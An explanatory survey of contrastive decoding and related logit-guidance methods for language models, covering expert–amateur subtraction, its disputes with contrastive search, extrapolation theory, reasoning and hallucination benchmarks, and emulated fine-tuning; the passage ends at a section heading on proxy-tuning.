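Human judgments are better evidence. About 20 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying round compared pairs of continuations. They judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, and more fluent 1.4 times as often. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, for example, they favoured contrastive decoding for coherence 71% of the time and nucleus sampling 20%. The advantage in fluency was less consistent. On stories from GPT-2 XL, the workers found nucleus sampling more fluent, 49% to 40%.

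### Which parts do the work

Without the plausibility rule, the method produced gibberish. MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000. Diversity rose to the maximum of 1.0 because the text rarely repeated itself.

Hiding the prompt from the amateur affected automatic coherence scores more than human judgments. When Li and colleagues gave the GPT-2 amateur the whole prompt, coherence scores fell from 0.69 to 0.63 on news, from 0.69 to 0.60 on Wikipedia and from 0.64 to 0.53 on stories, erasing roughly two-thirds of the lead over nucleus sampling. Human judges saw little difference, choosing the version with the hidden prompt as more coherent 42% of the time and the other version 40% of the time. This suggests that the automatic measure overstates how much hiding the prompt improved the writing.

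Searching for the highest-scoring text also worked better than sampling from the same scores. On Wikipedia, sampling lowered GPT-2 XL's MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.85 and its diversity from 0.89 to 0.81, although the results were still reasonable.

Within both model families, a larger gap in size between expert and amateur produced better text. Using one model in both roles made the text highly repetitive, and using an amateur larger than the expert also hurt quality. An amateur can also be too weak, as MAUVE was only 0.73 with a trigram model. Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes too many mistakes of other kinds, so subtracting it does not pick out the mistakes the expert tends to make. Merchant and Levy's trigram guides had some success in unlearning, perhaps because they were used as a pair and their shared faults cancelled out.

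Li and colleagues also tested whether an amateur trained on the expert's faults would do better. They collected repetitive text that the expert had produced with beam search and lightly tuned GPT-2 to imitate it. Diversity on stories rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but MAUVE fell from 0.94 to 0.90, and human judges preferred the result to nucleus sampling by margins broadly similar to before. The ordinary small model was already close to good enough. The amateur also doesn't have to come from the same developer as the expert. GPT-2 small worked as the amateur for GPT-J, which a different organisation had trained on different data but with the same vocabulary.

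Li and colleagues also checked whether the score ranks text sensibly. They computed the average score per token for three kinds of text following Wikipedia prompts.

| Text | Log-probability under the expert | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive output | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Nucleus sampling | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Original human text | −3.20 | 0.62 |

Ranking by the expert's probability alone puts the repetitive text first and the human text last. The contrastive score reverses this order, as the method requires, but it barely separates human text from sampled text. Subtracting a small model seems to detect loops well but drift much less well, and much of the improvement in coherence probably comes from the search and the hidden prompt.

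### A speaker and a listener

Li and colleagues also explain the method in terms of pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. A cooperative speaker tries to say things that are true, relevant, and not something the listener could have guessed. In their analogy, the expert is a knowledgeable speaker and the amateur is a less informed listener. A token is relevant if it has high probability under the expert, and uninformative if it has high probability under the amateur. The method's formula thus expresses Holtzman and colleagues' suspicion that people avoid stating the obvious when they write.

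A more formal reading treats decoding as a guessing game. Suppose a passage is equally likely to have come from the expert or the amateur. The probability that the expert wrote it is

P(expert wrote it) = P_expert / (P_expert + P_amateur)

where the terms on the right are the passage's probabilities under the two models. This rises with the ratio of the two probabilities, so the highest-scoring passage is also the one most clearly attributable to the expert. That is not quite the same as being the best passage. "NetMessage" would identify its author almost beyond doubt, with odds of nearly 40,000 to 1, and it is still a terrible next word.

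Several older methods are contrastive decoding with an unusual amateur. If the amateur gives every token the same probability, the subtraction has no effect and the method searches for the expert's most probable text. If the amateur is the expert with a shortened context, the result is the mutual-information score. If the amateur is a simple model that counts the word sequences in the passage so far, the subtraction penalises phrases that have already appeared. At a very low amateur temperature, this is close to the common rule that forbids repeating a sequence.

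### The dispute with contrastive search

Another method from 2022 has a confusingly similar name. Contrastive search uses only one model and penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones. It takes the model's few most probable tokens and scores each one:

score = (1 − w) × probability − w × highest similarity to any earlier token

Similarity here means how closely the model's internal representation of the new token matches its representation of an earlier one. The number w balances the two terms. Li and colleagues found that contrastive search did worse than contrastive decoding in automatic tests of MAUVE and coherence, but they did not ask human judges to compare the two.

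Su and Xu (2022) compared the two methods in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. They used GPT-2 XL, the same three kinds of text, and the contrastive decoding outputs that Li and colleagues had published, and set w to 0.6. Four native speakers judged 150 pairs of passages, choosing the passage in each pair that was more likely to have been written by a human.

| | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
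|---|---|---|---|
| Judges preferring contrastive search | 68.5% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| Judges preferring contrastive decoding | 29.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| MAUVE, contrastive search | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| MAUVE, contrastive decoding | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The judges preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by about two to one, although contrastive decoding scored clearly higher on MAUVE. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences.

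The two tests may conflict partly because MAUVE compares collections of text, whereas a judge sees only two passages and cannot tell whether a method covers the full range of human writing. Following Li and colleagues, Su and Xu also calculated MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each passage, and loops tend to develop late. One of their contrastive decoding examples starts as a plausible account of a Korean War battle and ends by repeating the word "company" dozens of times. The judges could penalise that ending, but a score based on the first half might exclude most of it.

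Su and Xu also reported that contrastive search was far more coherent, an apparent contradiction of Li and colleagues, but they measured coherence differently. Their measure, the average log-probability that another language model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to each token of the continuation, comes from *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), an earlier paper by Su and Nigel Collier. On news, contrastive search scored −1.39 and contrastive decoding −2.16. Greedy decoding scored best, at −0.47, despite having a diversity of under 4%. Predictable text therefore scores higher on this measure, and contrastive decoding is designed to avoid predictable text. Su and Xu recommend considering the measure together with diversity, and say that the balance between the two matches the human preferences better than MAUVE does.

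Su had an interest in the outcome as lead author of the paper that introduced contrastive search. But Li and colleagues were also testing their own method, and settling a question like this would take four consistent results from four sets of judges. Yang and colleagues, who also had a rival method to promote, added another comparison. Their method subtracts a simple model that counts word sequences in the passage so far, much like the last of the special cases above. Judges preferred it 1.30 times as often as contrastive decoding and 1.14 times as often as contrastive search. Its lead over contrastive decoding was clear on news, at 52% to 36%, but small on Wikipedia, at 37% to 33%.

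Yang and colleagues' other results are more damaging to contrastive decoding. When they repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment, nucleus sampling scored between 0.01 and 0.04 higher than contrastive decoding on MAUVE for all three kinds of text. With the smaller GPT-2 Medium as the expert and the same amateur, contrastive decoding's diversity on stories fell from 0.83 to 0.68, which fits the earlier finding that the method needs a large gap in size. Diversity also dropped sharply when they generated 512 or 768 tokens instead of 256. Their own method needs no second neural network and runs about as fast as greedy decoding, so if the goal is only to prevent loops, it can be done with less computation than running an amateur requires.

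Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared fourteen decoding methods on Llama 2 7B, tuning the settings separately for each dataset. On the base model, contrastive decoding's MAUVE scores were 0.85 on news, 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.73 on stories. These were well above greedy decoding's scores of 0.40, 0.23 and 0.13, but nucleus sampling scored at least 0.95 on all three. Contrastive search also scored higher than contrastive decoding. Their MAUVE ranking in 2022 was the reverse, so that ranking does not hold for every model.

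With the chat version of Llama 2, greedy decoding's scores rose to 0.58, 0.78 and 0.81, because chat training had already removed much of the repetition. This left contrastive decoding much less to correct. Chat training also concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so the plausibility rule should leave fewer candidates for the amateur to influence. Contrastive decoding still had the highest win rate of the fourteen methods on an instruction-following test, at 81.2% compared with 76.4% for greedy decoding, though several other methods came within two points of it.

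### Summarisation, where small models are often right

Contrastive decoding relies on the tokens the amateur rates most probable being bad ones. This assumption is reasonable for stories, where the most probable continuation is often a cliché or a repetition. It is a poor assumption for summaries and translations, where the source text largely determines what a good output looks like and even a small model's most probable token tends to be sensible.

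Li and colleagues reported this limitation. They fine-tuned a small version of BART, a model often used for summarising, on summaries and used it as the amateur. The resulting summaries overlapped less with human ones than those from plain beam search did. Both models' most probable summaries were already good, so subtracting the amateur penalised words that belonged in them.

Tuning the strength of the penalty seems to limit the damage without producing much benefit. Shi and colleagues found that contrastive decoding with Llama 2 7B scored 27.4 and 23.7 for overlap with reference summaries on two sets of news articles, compared with 27.2 and 23.4 for greedy decoding. On German-to-English translation, it scored 28.4, slightly below the 28.8 for greedy decoding.

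### Using several amateurs

A single amateur may not share all of the expert's faults, so *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) subtracts several at once. One version of the method subtracts the average of the amateurs' log-probabilities for each token. Another sets the penalty according to the fraction of amateurs that rank the token among their top choices, so a single outlying amateur has less influence.

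Judges found text generated with three amateur models more coherent than text from ordinary contrastive decoding 57.6% of the time, and rated the two about equally fluent. Generation took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long. It is hard to know how much of the improvement is real, because the baseline does not seem to match the 2022 method. Sen and colleagues say they used the same models, data and measures, but they report a diversity of 0.65 for contrastive decoding on news, while Li and colleagues reported 0.92 and 0.94.

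One possible reason is confusion over the symbol α. Sen and colleagues use it for the strength of the penalty and set it to 0.1, the value Li and colleagues chose for the plausibility threshold. At that strength, if the amateur gives one token ten times the probability of another, the penalty lowers the first token's probability relative to the second by only about a fifth. In the original method, with an amateur temperature of 1, the penalty would lower it by nine-tenths.

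Sen and colleagues also replaced one of the three general-purpose amateurs with a model trained on toxic comments. A classifier's formality score for the generated Wikipedia text rose from 0.74 to 0.83, while MAUVE and coherence each fell by 0.01. The toxic amateur has the same function as the anti-expert in DExperts.

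## Why subtracting a weaker model helps, and when it hurts

Li and colleagues explained contrastive decoding as removing the large model's faults, which are more pronounced in the small model. This doesn't predict how much to subtract, or why the smallest amateur in a family tends to work best. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gave a more exact account, that the subtraction estimates the output of a much larger model that nobody has trained.

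### Extrapolating to a larger model

Models from one family usually learn from the same text and differ mainly in size. If a token's logit is 2 in the small model and 5 in the large one, it would probably be higher than 5 in a still larger model. Chang and colleagues assume that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, so multiplying the size by ten always changes a given token's logit by the same amount.

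With an amateur temperature of T, contrastive decoding computes

score = expert logit − (amateur logit / T)

If T is above 1, this can be rearranged as

score = (1 − 1/T) × [expert logit + λ × (expert logit − amateur logit)], where λ = 1/(T − 1)

The part in square brackets is the gentler form of contrastive decoding from the previous section. It starts at the expert's point on the line and continues in the same direction, by λ times the distance between the two models. If the line really is straight, the result is the logit of a model with this size:

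hypothetical size = expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^λ

For example, the Pythia family includes models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, a ratio of about 99. The pair imitates a model with nearly 70 billion parameters at λ = 0.5 and about 680 billion at λ = 1. The factor in front of the brackets only shrinks the gaps between logits, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

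This explains several earlier findings. A larger gap in size between the models helps because extrapolation works better from a longer stretch of the line. Using models from the same family helps because the method extrapolates every difference between them, including differences in their training data. In Chang and colleagues' example, an amateur that mentions Biden more often relative to Trump than the expert does pushes the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president after the 2020 election. They suggest that the best strength varies between tasks because the straight line fits some tasks better than others.

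The theorem doesn't cover the original experiments, which used temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5, because λ grows without limit as T falls towards 1. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why low temperatures help with some creative writing. The main assumption can't be checked with only two models, since any two points lie on a straight line.

### When the obvious answer loses

The assumption is least reliable for easy questions. Chang and colleagues describe a question whose clues point to bees. A tiny model gets it right, while a larger model also gives some probability to "invertebrates", a possible but poor answer because the clues involve flying and many invertebrates can't fly. The following probabilities are invented to show what happens next, with "cattle" standing in for all the wrong answers.

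| | Bees | Invertebrates | Cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.398 |
| Large model | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Large model ÷ small model | 1.25 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive decoding, λ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Contrastive decoding, λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The large model gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model does, yet for any λ above about 0.55 contrastive decoding ranks "invertebrates" above it. The plausibility threshold doesn't prevent this, because at α = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.075 and "invertebrates" exceeds it.

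The word is 50 times as probable under the large model as under the small one, and extrapolating at λ = 1 multiplies its probability by 50 again, to 5 before rescaling. The probability of "bees" can't rise that much because it is already 0.75. Chang and colleagues call this problem "obvious blindness". It should be worse with a more capable amateur, which will already give high probabilities to more of the obvious answers, and this is another reason to choose a very small one.

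### Fitting a curve instead of a line

Models of intermediate size can show where a trend levels off. If a 1-billion-parameter model in the example already gave "invertebrates" a probability of 0.09, a much larger model would probably stay close to 0.10, well below "bees". Chang and colleagues built this idea into a method called Asymptotic Probability Decoding. For each token, it fits a curve to the probabilities from several models:

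probability at size s = final probability + a × e^(−b × (s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of model size, and a, b and d are positive numbers that set the curve's height, steepness and starting point. The curve is flat when s is below d. As s increases, the last term approaches zero and the curve approaches the final probability, which is the estimate for an infinitely large model. The formula describes probabilities that fall with model size, so when a token's probability rises instead, the method fits the curve to 1 minus that probability.

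Running a whole family of models and fitting thousands of curves at every step would be far too slow. Chang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the amateur so that the ordinary subtraction would give the final probabilities directly:

1. Every model in the family up to the expert computes probabilities for the same text. The method keeps the expert's 20 most probable tokens and a random selection of others.
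2. Subtracting the current amateur from the expert gives an estimate of each token's final probability.
3. A small neural network looks for a curve that ends at this estimate and passes close to the real models' probabilities.
4. If the best curve fits badly, the estimate is probably wrong, so training adjusts the amateur to change it.

Training also penalises large changes to the amateur's logits. Without this penalty, the amateur tended to give every token the same logit, which left the expert's predictions unchanged. The fine-tuning used a million lines of Wikipedia, 1.6% of the total. After fine-tuning, generation takes no more compute than ordinary contrastive decoding.

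The first test measured factual accuracy in continuations of Wikipedia sentences, mainly by the percentage of named entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.6 and a limit of the 20 most probable tokens, this percentage fell from 40.9% under contrastive decoding to 40.0% for Pythia 6.9B, and from 36.0% to 32.3% for OPT-6.7B. The variety of word pairs hardly changed, but severe repetition rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of continuations for Pythia and from 2.5% to 5.2% for OPT. Some errors may have disappeared because the text had less new content.

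The second test, on question answering, is better evidence for the theory. It measured perplexity on the correct answer (lower is better), using only questions where the model already ranked a correct answer among its top 20 tokens.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | With contrastive decoding | With the fitted curve | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
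| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
| QASC, question and relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |

The two rows for QASC, a set of science questions, differ only in whether the prompt contains the facts needed to answer them. Without the facts, the two methods do equally well. With the facts, the answers are much more obvious, and ordinary contrastive decoding gives almost no benefit while the fitted curve clearly improves perplexity, as obvious blindness would predict. Accuracy moved less than perplexity, with the fitted curve at 87.4% and contrastive decoding at 86.2% with the facts in the prompt.

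On LAMBADA and CommonsenseQA, the guided 6.9-billion-parameter model even has lower perplexity than Pythia 12B. However, the temperatures for both forms of guidance were tuned for each task, and the tests did not include problems that require several steps of reasoning.

### Word problems, common sense and facts

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested problems of that kind. They used a score with separate settings for strength and plausibility:

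score = (1 + λ) × expert logit − λ × amateur logit

This is the extrapolation formula again, with λ written explicitly instead of through the amateur's temperature. The plausibility threshold α works as before.

The experts were untuned models from Meta's first LLaMA family, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The amateur had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture and training data. O'Brien and Lewis set λ to 0.5 and α to 0.1, and compared the method with greedy decoding. For the mathematical problems, the prompt contained eight worked examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 65-billion-parameter model.

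| Test | Greedy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
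| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains on GSM8K held for every size of expert, from 3.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to about 8 for the 30-billion-parameter model. They also held when the model generated 20 solutions and took the most common answer, with accuracy rising from 68.0% to 74.0%. At λ = 0.25, the largest model reached 57.7%, slightly above the published score for GPT-3.5. That was a strong result in 2023, but the models still got about half of these school problems wrong.

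Contrastive decoding helped less on tests of common sense. On the two that required a written answer, it lowered the average for the three smaller experts and raised it by 0.8 points for the largest. Across eight multiple-choice tests, it raised the average by about 1 point, with most of the gain coming from HellaSwag and a set of difficult science questions. The printed averages show a gain of 2.5 points because the contrastive averages leave out one of the harder tests.

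The method also depends heavily on its settings. At λ = 1, the largest model's GSM8K score was 44.6%, well below its score with greedy decoding. Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the greedy score to 49.9%, while using a checkpoint of the same amateur from a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%. An amateur can therefore be useful because it has had less training, even if it isn't especially small. This fits the extrapolation account, with amount of training taking the place of model size.

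Image generation has a close parallel. Diffusion models create images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) steers such a model using a smaller, less trained version of it. At each step, the method takes the main model's prediction and shifts it further away from the weaker model's.

### What changes in the reasoning

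O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems to find out where the improvement came from. With contrastive decoding, solutions that missed a step fell from 22 to 20, and misunderstandings of the problem fell from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These differences are too small to settle much. However, in a separate test on 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, contrastive decoding also slightly reduced accuracy on bare multiplication and subtraction, from 58.4% to 57.6%, so better calculation does not explain the improvement.

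A larger analysis, of 26,000 sampled solutions, found that contrastive decoding copied fewer words from the question. The solutions stayed about the same length and followed the expected format about as often, so neither length nor format explains the improvement. Small models plausibly copy more than large ones, and repeating the question does nothing to solve it. Still, the analysis shows only that less copying and better answers occurred together.

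Contrastive decoding stopped helping on GSM8K when the prompts had no worked reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the problems are then too hard even for the expert, which leaves little difference between the models to amplify. They explain the lack of improvement on MATH similarly. If they are right, contrastive decoding should help most on problems of moderate difficulty, which the expert can often solve and the amateur usually can't.

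The losses on factual recall could be another case of obvious blindness, since even a small model gets many well-known facts right. The experiments don't test this directly. The TriviaQA score is also imprecise, because about half of a sample of answers marked wrong were actually right, both with and without contrastive decoding. Correcting for this left the gap at about 2 points.

### Contrasts within one model

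A single model can supply both the stronger and the weaker predictions. DoLa, a 2023 method by Chuang and colleagues, contrasts the predictions of a model's later layers with those of its earlier ones. Other methods run the same model with and without a document in its prompt, and favour the tokens that the document makes more likely. *Beyond Tokens* describes DeCoRe, which switches off the parts of a model that retrieve information from its context and subtracts the resulting predictions. For models that also take images, the second run might use a blurred or noisy picture. Chang and colleagues interpret several of these methods as extrapolation too, for example towards a model with more layers or more context. The weakened run needs to be worse in the particular way that the method is meant to correct.

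### Hallucination in models that see images

The image methods had trouble meeting that requirement. Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there, perhaps because those objects often appear in similar scenes. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the image, on the theory that the model will then rely more on such associations. It then subtracts the resulting predictions from those for the original image.

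The standard test, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is yes for half of them. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that on one set of images, visual contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6% and its share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46%. On another set, where the model already said yes 54% of the time, the share rose to 63% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

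The noise made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy predictions pushed it towards "yes". This improves the score whenever the model begins with too many "no" answers, even if it gets no better at recognising objects. Yin and colleagues checked this with two changes that don't improve recognition. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised accuracy on the first set to 87.6%, and forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers were nearly tied raised it to 89.6%, more than visual contrastive decoding did.

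A second side effect comes from the plausibility threshold. Many of the reported gains were over random sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes-or-no question. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling will sometimes pick the wrong answer. A threshold of α = 0.1 removes every token below 9.12%, leaving only "no". On one set of questions, sampling alone scored 83.8%, sampling with the threshold 85.4%, and the full method 86.6%. On two harder sets, the threshold alone came within 0.1 points of the full method. The threshold therefore explains most of the improvement in this comparison, and the push towards "yes" may explain some of the rest.

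*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to captions and newer models. The next table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
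| Sampling with the threshold only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Plain greedy decoding was best for all three models, and the threshold worked better without the contrast. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of a similar size gave 51.4% for LLaVA, compared with 57.2% for the real contrast. This result is damaging because random numbers contain no information about the image.

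To see what had gone wrong, Bendre and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on LLaVA's internal activations to detect whether an object was present. The classifiers still worked fairly well when the image was noisy, so both sides of the subtraction contained much of the same information about the object, and it cancelled out. What remained was almost useless for telling false "yes" answers from true ones. Adding the same constant to every "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy on POPE, higher than greedy decoding and all three contrastive methods they tried. However, they chose the constant using the same questions they tested it on.

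The harm to other tasks is less certain. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that visual contrastive decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score on the NoCaps benchmark by 45%, whereas Yin and colleagues found a drop of only about 3%, from 83.8 to 81.2. The two evaluations presumably used different settings, but neither showed an improvement over the model's normal output.

The same objections apply less strongly to the word problems. O'Brien and Lewis compared most of their results with greedy decoding, so a threshold that only made sampling greedier could not have produced those gains. When they sampled, they also tested the threshold alone. It helped when the model generated one solution but not when the answer was chosen by a vote over many, while the full method helped in both cases.

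### Current models

It is unclear whether subtracting a smaller model still improves reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis worked almost entirely with untuned models and said that larger, tuned ones needed further study. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to reason at length, and small models have become much more capable. *LightReasoner* (2025) points out that contrastive decoding needs a large gap in ability between expert and amateur, which is harder to find when the small model is also capable.

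Later results for this kind of contrast are modest. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports that contrasting with a smaller amateur model raised the GSM8K score of Llama 2 7B from 14.3% to 15.4%, and that of a fine-tuned version from 27.1% to 28.4%. Llama 2 is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran contrastive decoding on tuned models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1-billion-parameter amateur and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-1.7B. They measured the contrast for the token that contrastive decoding ranked highest. Its absolute value was less than 1 at 81% of positions, so at λ = 0.5 the amateur would change that token's weight by a factor of less than 1.65. A small adjustment can still decide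 a close choice, but the amateur has little influence on most of the text. The experiments were designed to measure generation speed and don't establish that the contrast improves the answers.

Contrasts within one reasoning model have produced clearer gains. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a contrast only at steps where the model is unusually uncertain compared with its recent output. The weaker model in this contrast is the same model reading a copy of its own reasoning in which neutral placeholders replace the tokens it was most confident about. The method raised average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems by 1.7 to 5.0 points for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.8%.

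Tang and colleagues chose their settings on the 2025 AIME, one of the four sets, and kept them for the other three, where accuracy also rose. The sets are small, and a different method of intervening at uncertain steps did better in some cases. With the 8-billion-parameter model on one competition, for example, that method scored 53.3% against 47.9% for the contrast. The results show that a contrast can still improve a current reasoning model's answers, but not that a smaller amateur would have the same effect.

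Small models can also steer current large models towards shorter reasoning. Models like Qwen3-32B often find the right answer and then check it repeatedly. In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B twice beside the large model, once prompted to go straight to the answer and once prompted to double-check everything. They added the difference between the two sets of logits to the large model's logits at λ = 5, and limited the choice to tokens in the large model's own nucleus.

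Across seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, this cut the length of the reasoning by 31%. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen describe as unchanged. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning was 46% shorter and accuracy fell by 2.4 points, so shortening the reasoning may sacrifice some accuracy. Generation was 24% faster overall, even including the time spent running the small model.

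Luo and Chen ran the kind of control that the image studies lacked. They kept the sizes of the adjustments but assigned them to random tokens in the nucleus, and reasoning length changed by only 1%. Reversing the sign of λ made the reasoning 26% longer on the 2025 AIME. The shortening therefore depends on which tokens the small model favours.

Most of the savings came after the correct answer first appeared, where predictions under the two instructions differed most. Luo and Chen argue that a small model can recognise the start of another check mostly from how the text is written, even if it can't solve the problem. Larger guides were no better at this. At the same strength, guides with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters removed close to 60% of the reasoning on the 2025 AIME, and accuracy fell.

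## Carrying fine-tuning from a small model to a large one

Luo and Chen got their contrast by giving one small model two different prompts. Another way to get a contrast is to compare a small model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning would have changed a large model in much the same way, adding that difference to the large model's logits should give it the benefit of fine-tuning without training it. Two groups proposed this at about the same time, one starting from the theory of reinforcement learning and the other from DExperts.

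### Reading a reward out of a tuned model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, set out to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning. They began with a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward r for each response but pays a penalty for moving away from its base model. Training looks for the model that maximises

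average reward − β × average of log(tuned probability / base probability)

Both averages run over the tuned model's own responses. The second one is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets its price. The best solution has a simple form:

tuned probability = base probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × e^(r/β) over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

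r = β × log(tuned probability / base probability) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which responses the reward favours. Multiplying the log-ratio of the tuned model to its base by β therefore gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. This also works for a model trained without rewards, because if we define the reward as β times the log-ratio, the formula gives exactly the tuned model.

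The reward is now separate from the base model, so it can go with a base of a different size. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning:

emulated probability ∝ large base probability × (small tuned probability / small base probability)

This is the product form of the guidance formula at λ = 1. The derivation also shows that doubling λ has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model. It doesn't establish that a large model trained on the same examples would have ended up with the same reward, but most of the experiments below bear on that question.

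These probabilities are for whole responses, and computing Z would require a sum over every response the model could give. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply the formula to one token at a time, given the text so far, and rescale the probabilities at each step.

This shortcut does not account for where a token leads. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and after either one the small base model gives a good ending and a bad ending a probability of 0.5 each. Tuning changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, so the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5. The large base model gives the good ending a probability of 0.8 after A but only 0.2 after B. When the multipliers are applied to whole responses, A's total weight is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, while B's is multiplied by 0.7. The token-by-token version normalizes the probabilities at each step, which removes these factors, so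 it does not shift probability toward A. If the multipliers were applied to the small base model itself, both factors would be exactly 1 and the shortcut would introduce no error.

Comparing whole candidates is one alternative. Weak-to-strong search, which *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists among related methods, ranks candidates by the small pair's log-ratio.

### Facts from pretraining, helpfulness from fine-tuning

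Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but doesn't identify the right city. The small base model gives high probability to his birth year as well as to two cities, so the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the base model's is higher for places than for years. The large base model favours the right city over other cities but might answer with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the right city the most likely answer.

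The same arithmetic also works in reverse, applying the contrast from a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model. Comparing the two combinations shows what each stage of training contributes. Mitchell and colleagues compared them in three model families, the largest of which was Falcon, with models of 7 and 180 billion parameters. They used 256 everyday chatbot requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

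On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, combining a large base model with small-scale fine-tuning scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy and lower for helpfulness. Combining a small base model with large-scale fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the common view that models get their knowledge from pretraining and learn how to use it from fine-tuning.

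The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 found errors in about half of a sample of 100 answers, but human annotators agreed with it on whether an answer contained an error only 61% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 may well be a better fact-checker than the annotators, but the measure is noisy, so it supports broad patterns better than precise percentages.

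Researchers can also mix contrasts from different kinds of fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then used a weighted average of their two contrasts. Changing the weight moved the output smoothly between the two aims without retraining. Using a 70-billion-parameter base model made the output more helpful at a given level of harm.

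They were also concerned about ratios of tiny probabilities, the reason DExperts and contrastive decoding limit the candidate tokens. They tried switching off the adjustment for tokens outside the small tuned model's nucleus. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at p = 0.95, but rose to 0.352 at 0.9 and 0.348 at 0.8. The paper describes this as a mild improvement, though errors rose at two of the three settings.

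### Proxy-tuning and its 88%

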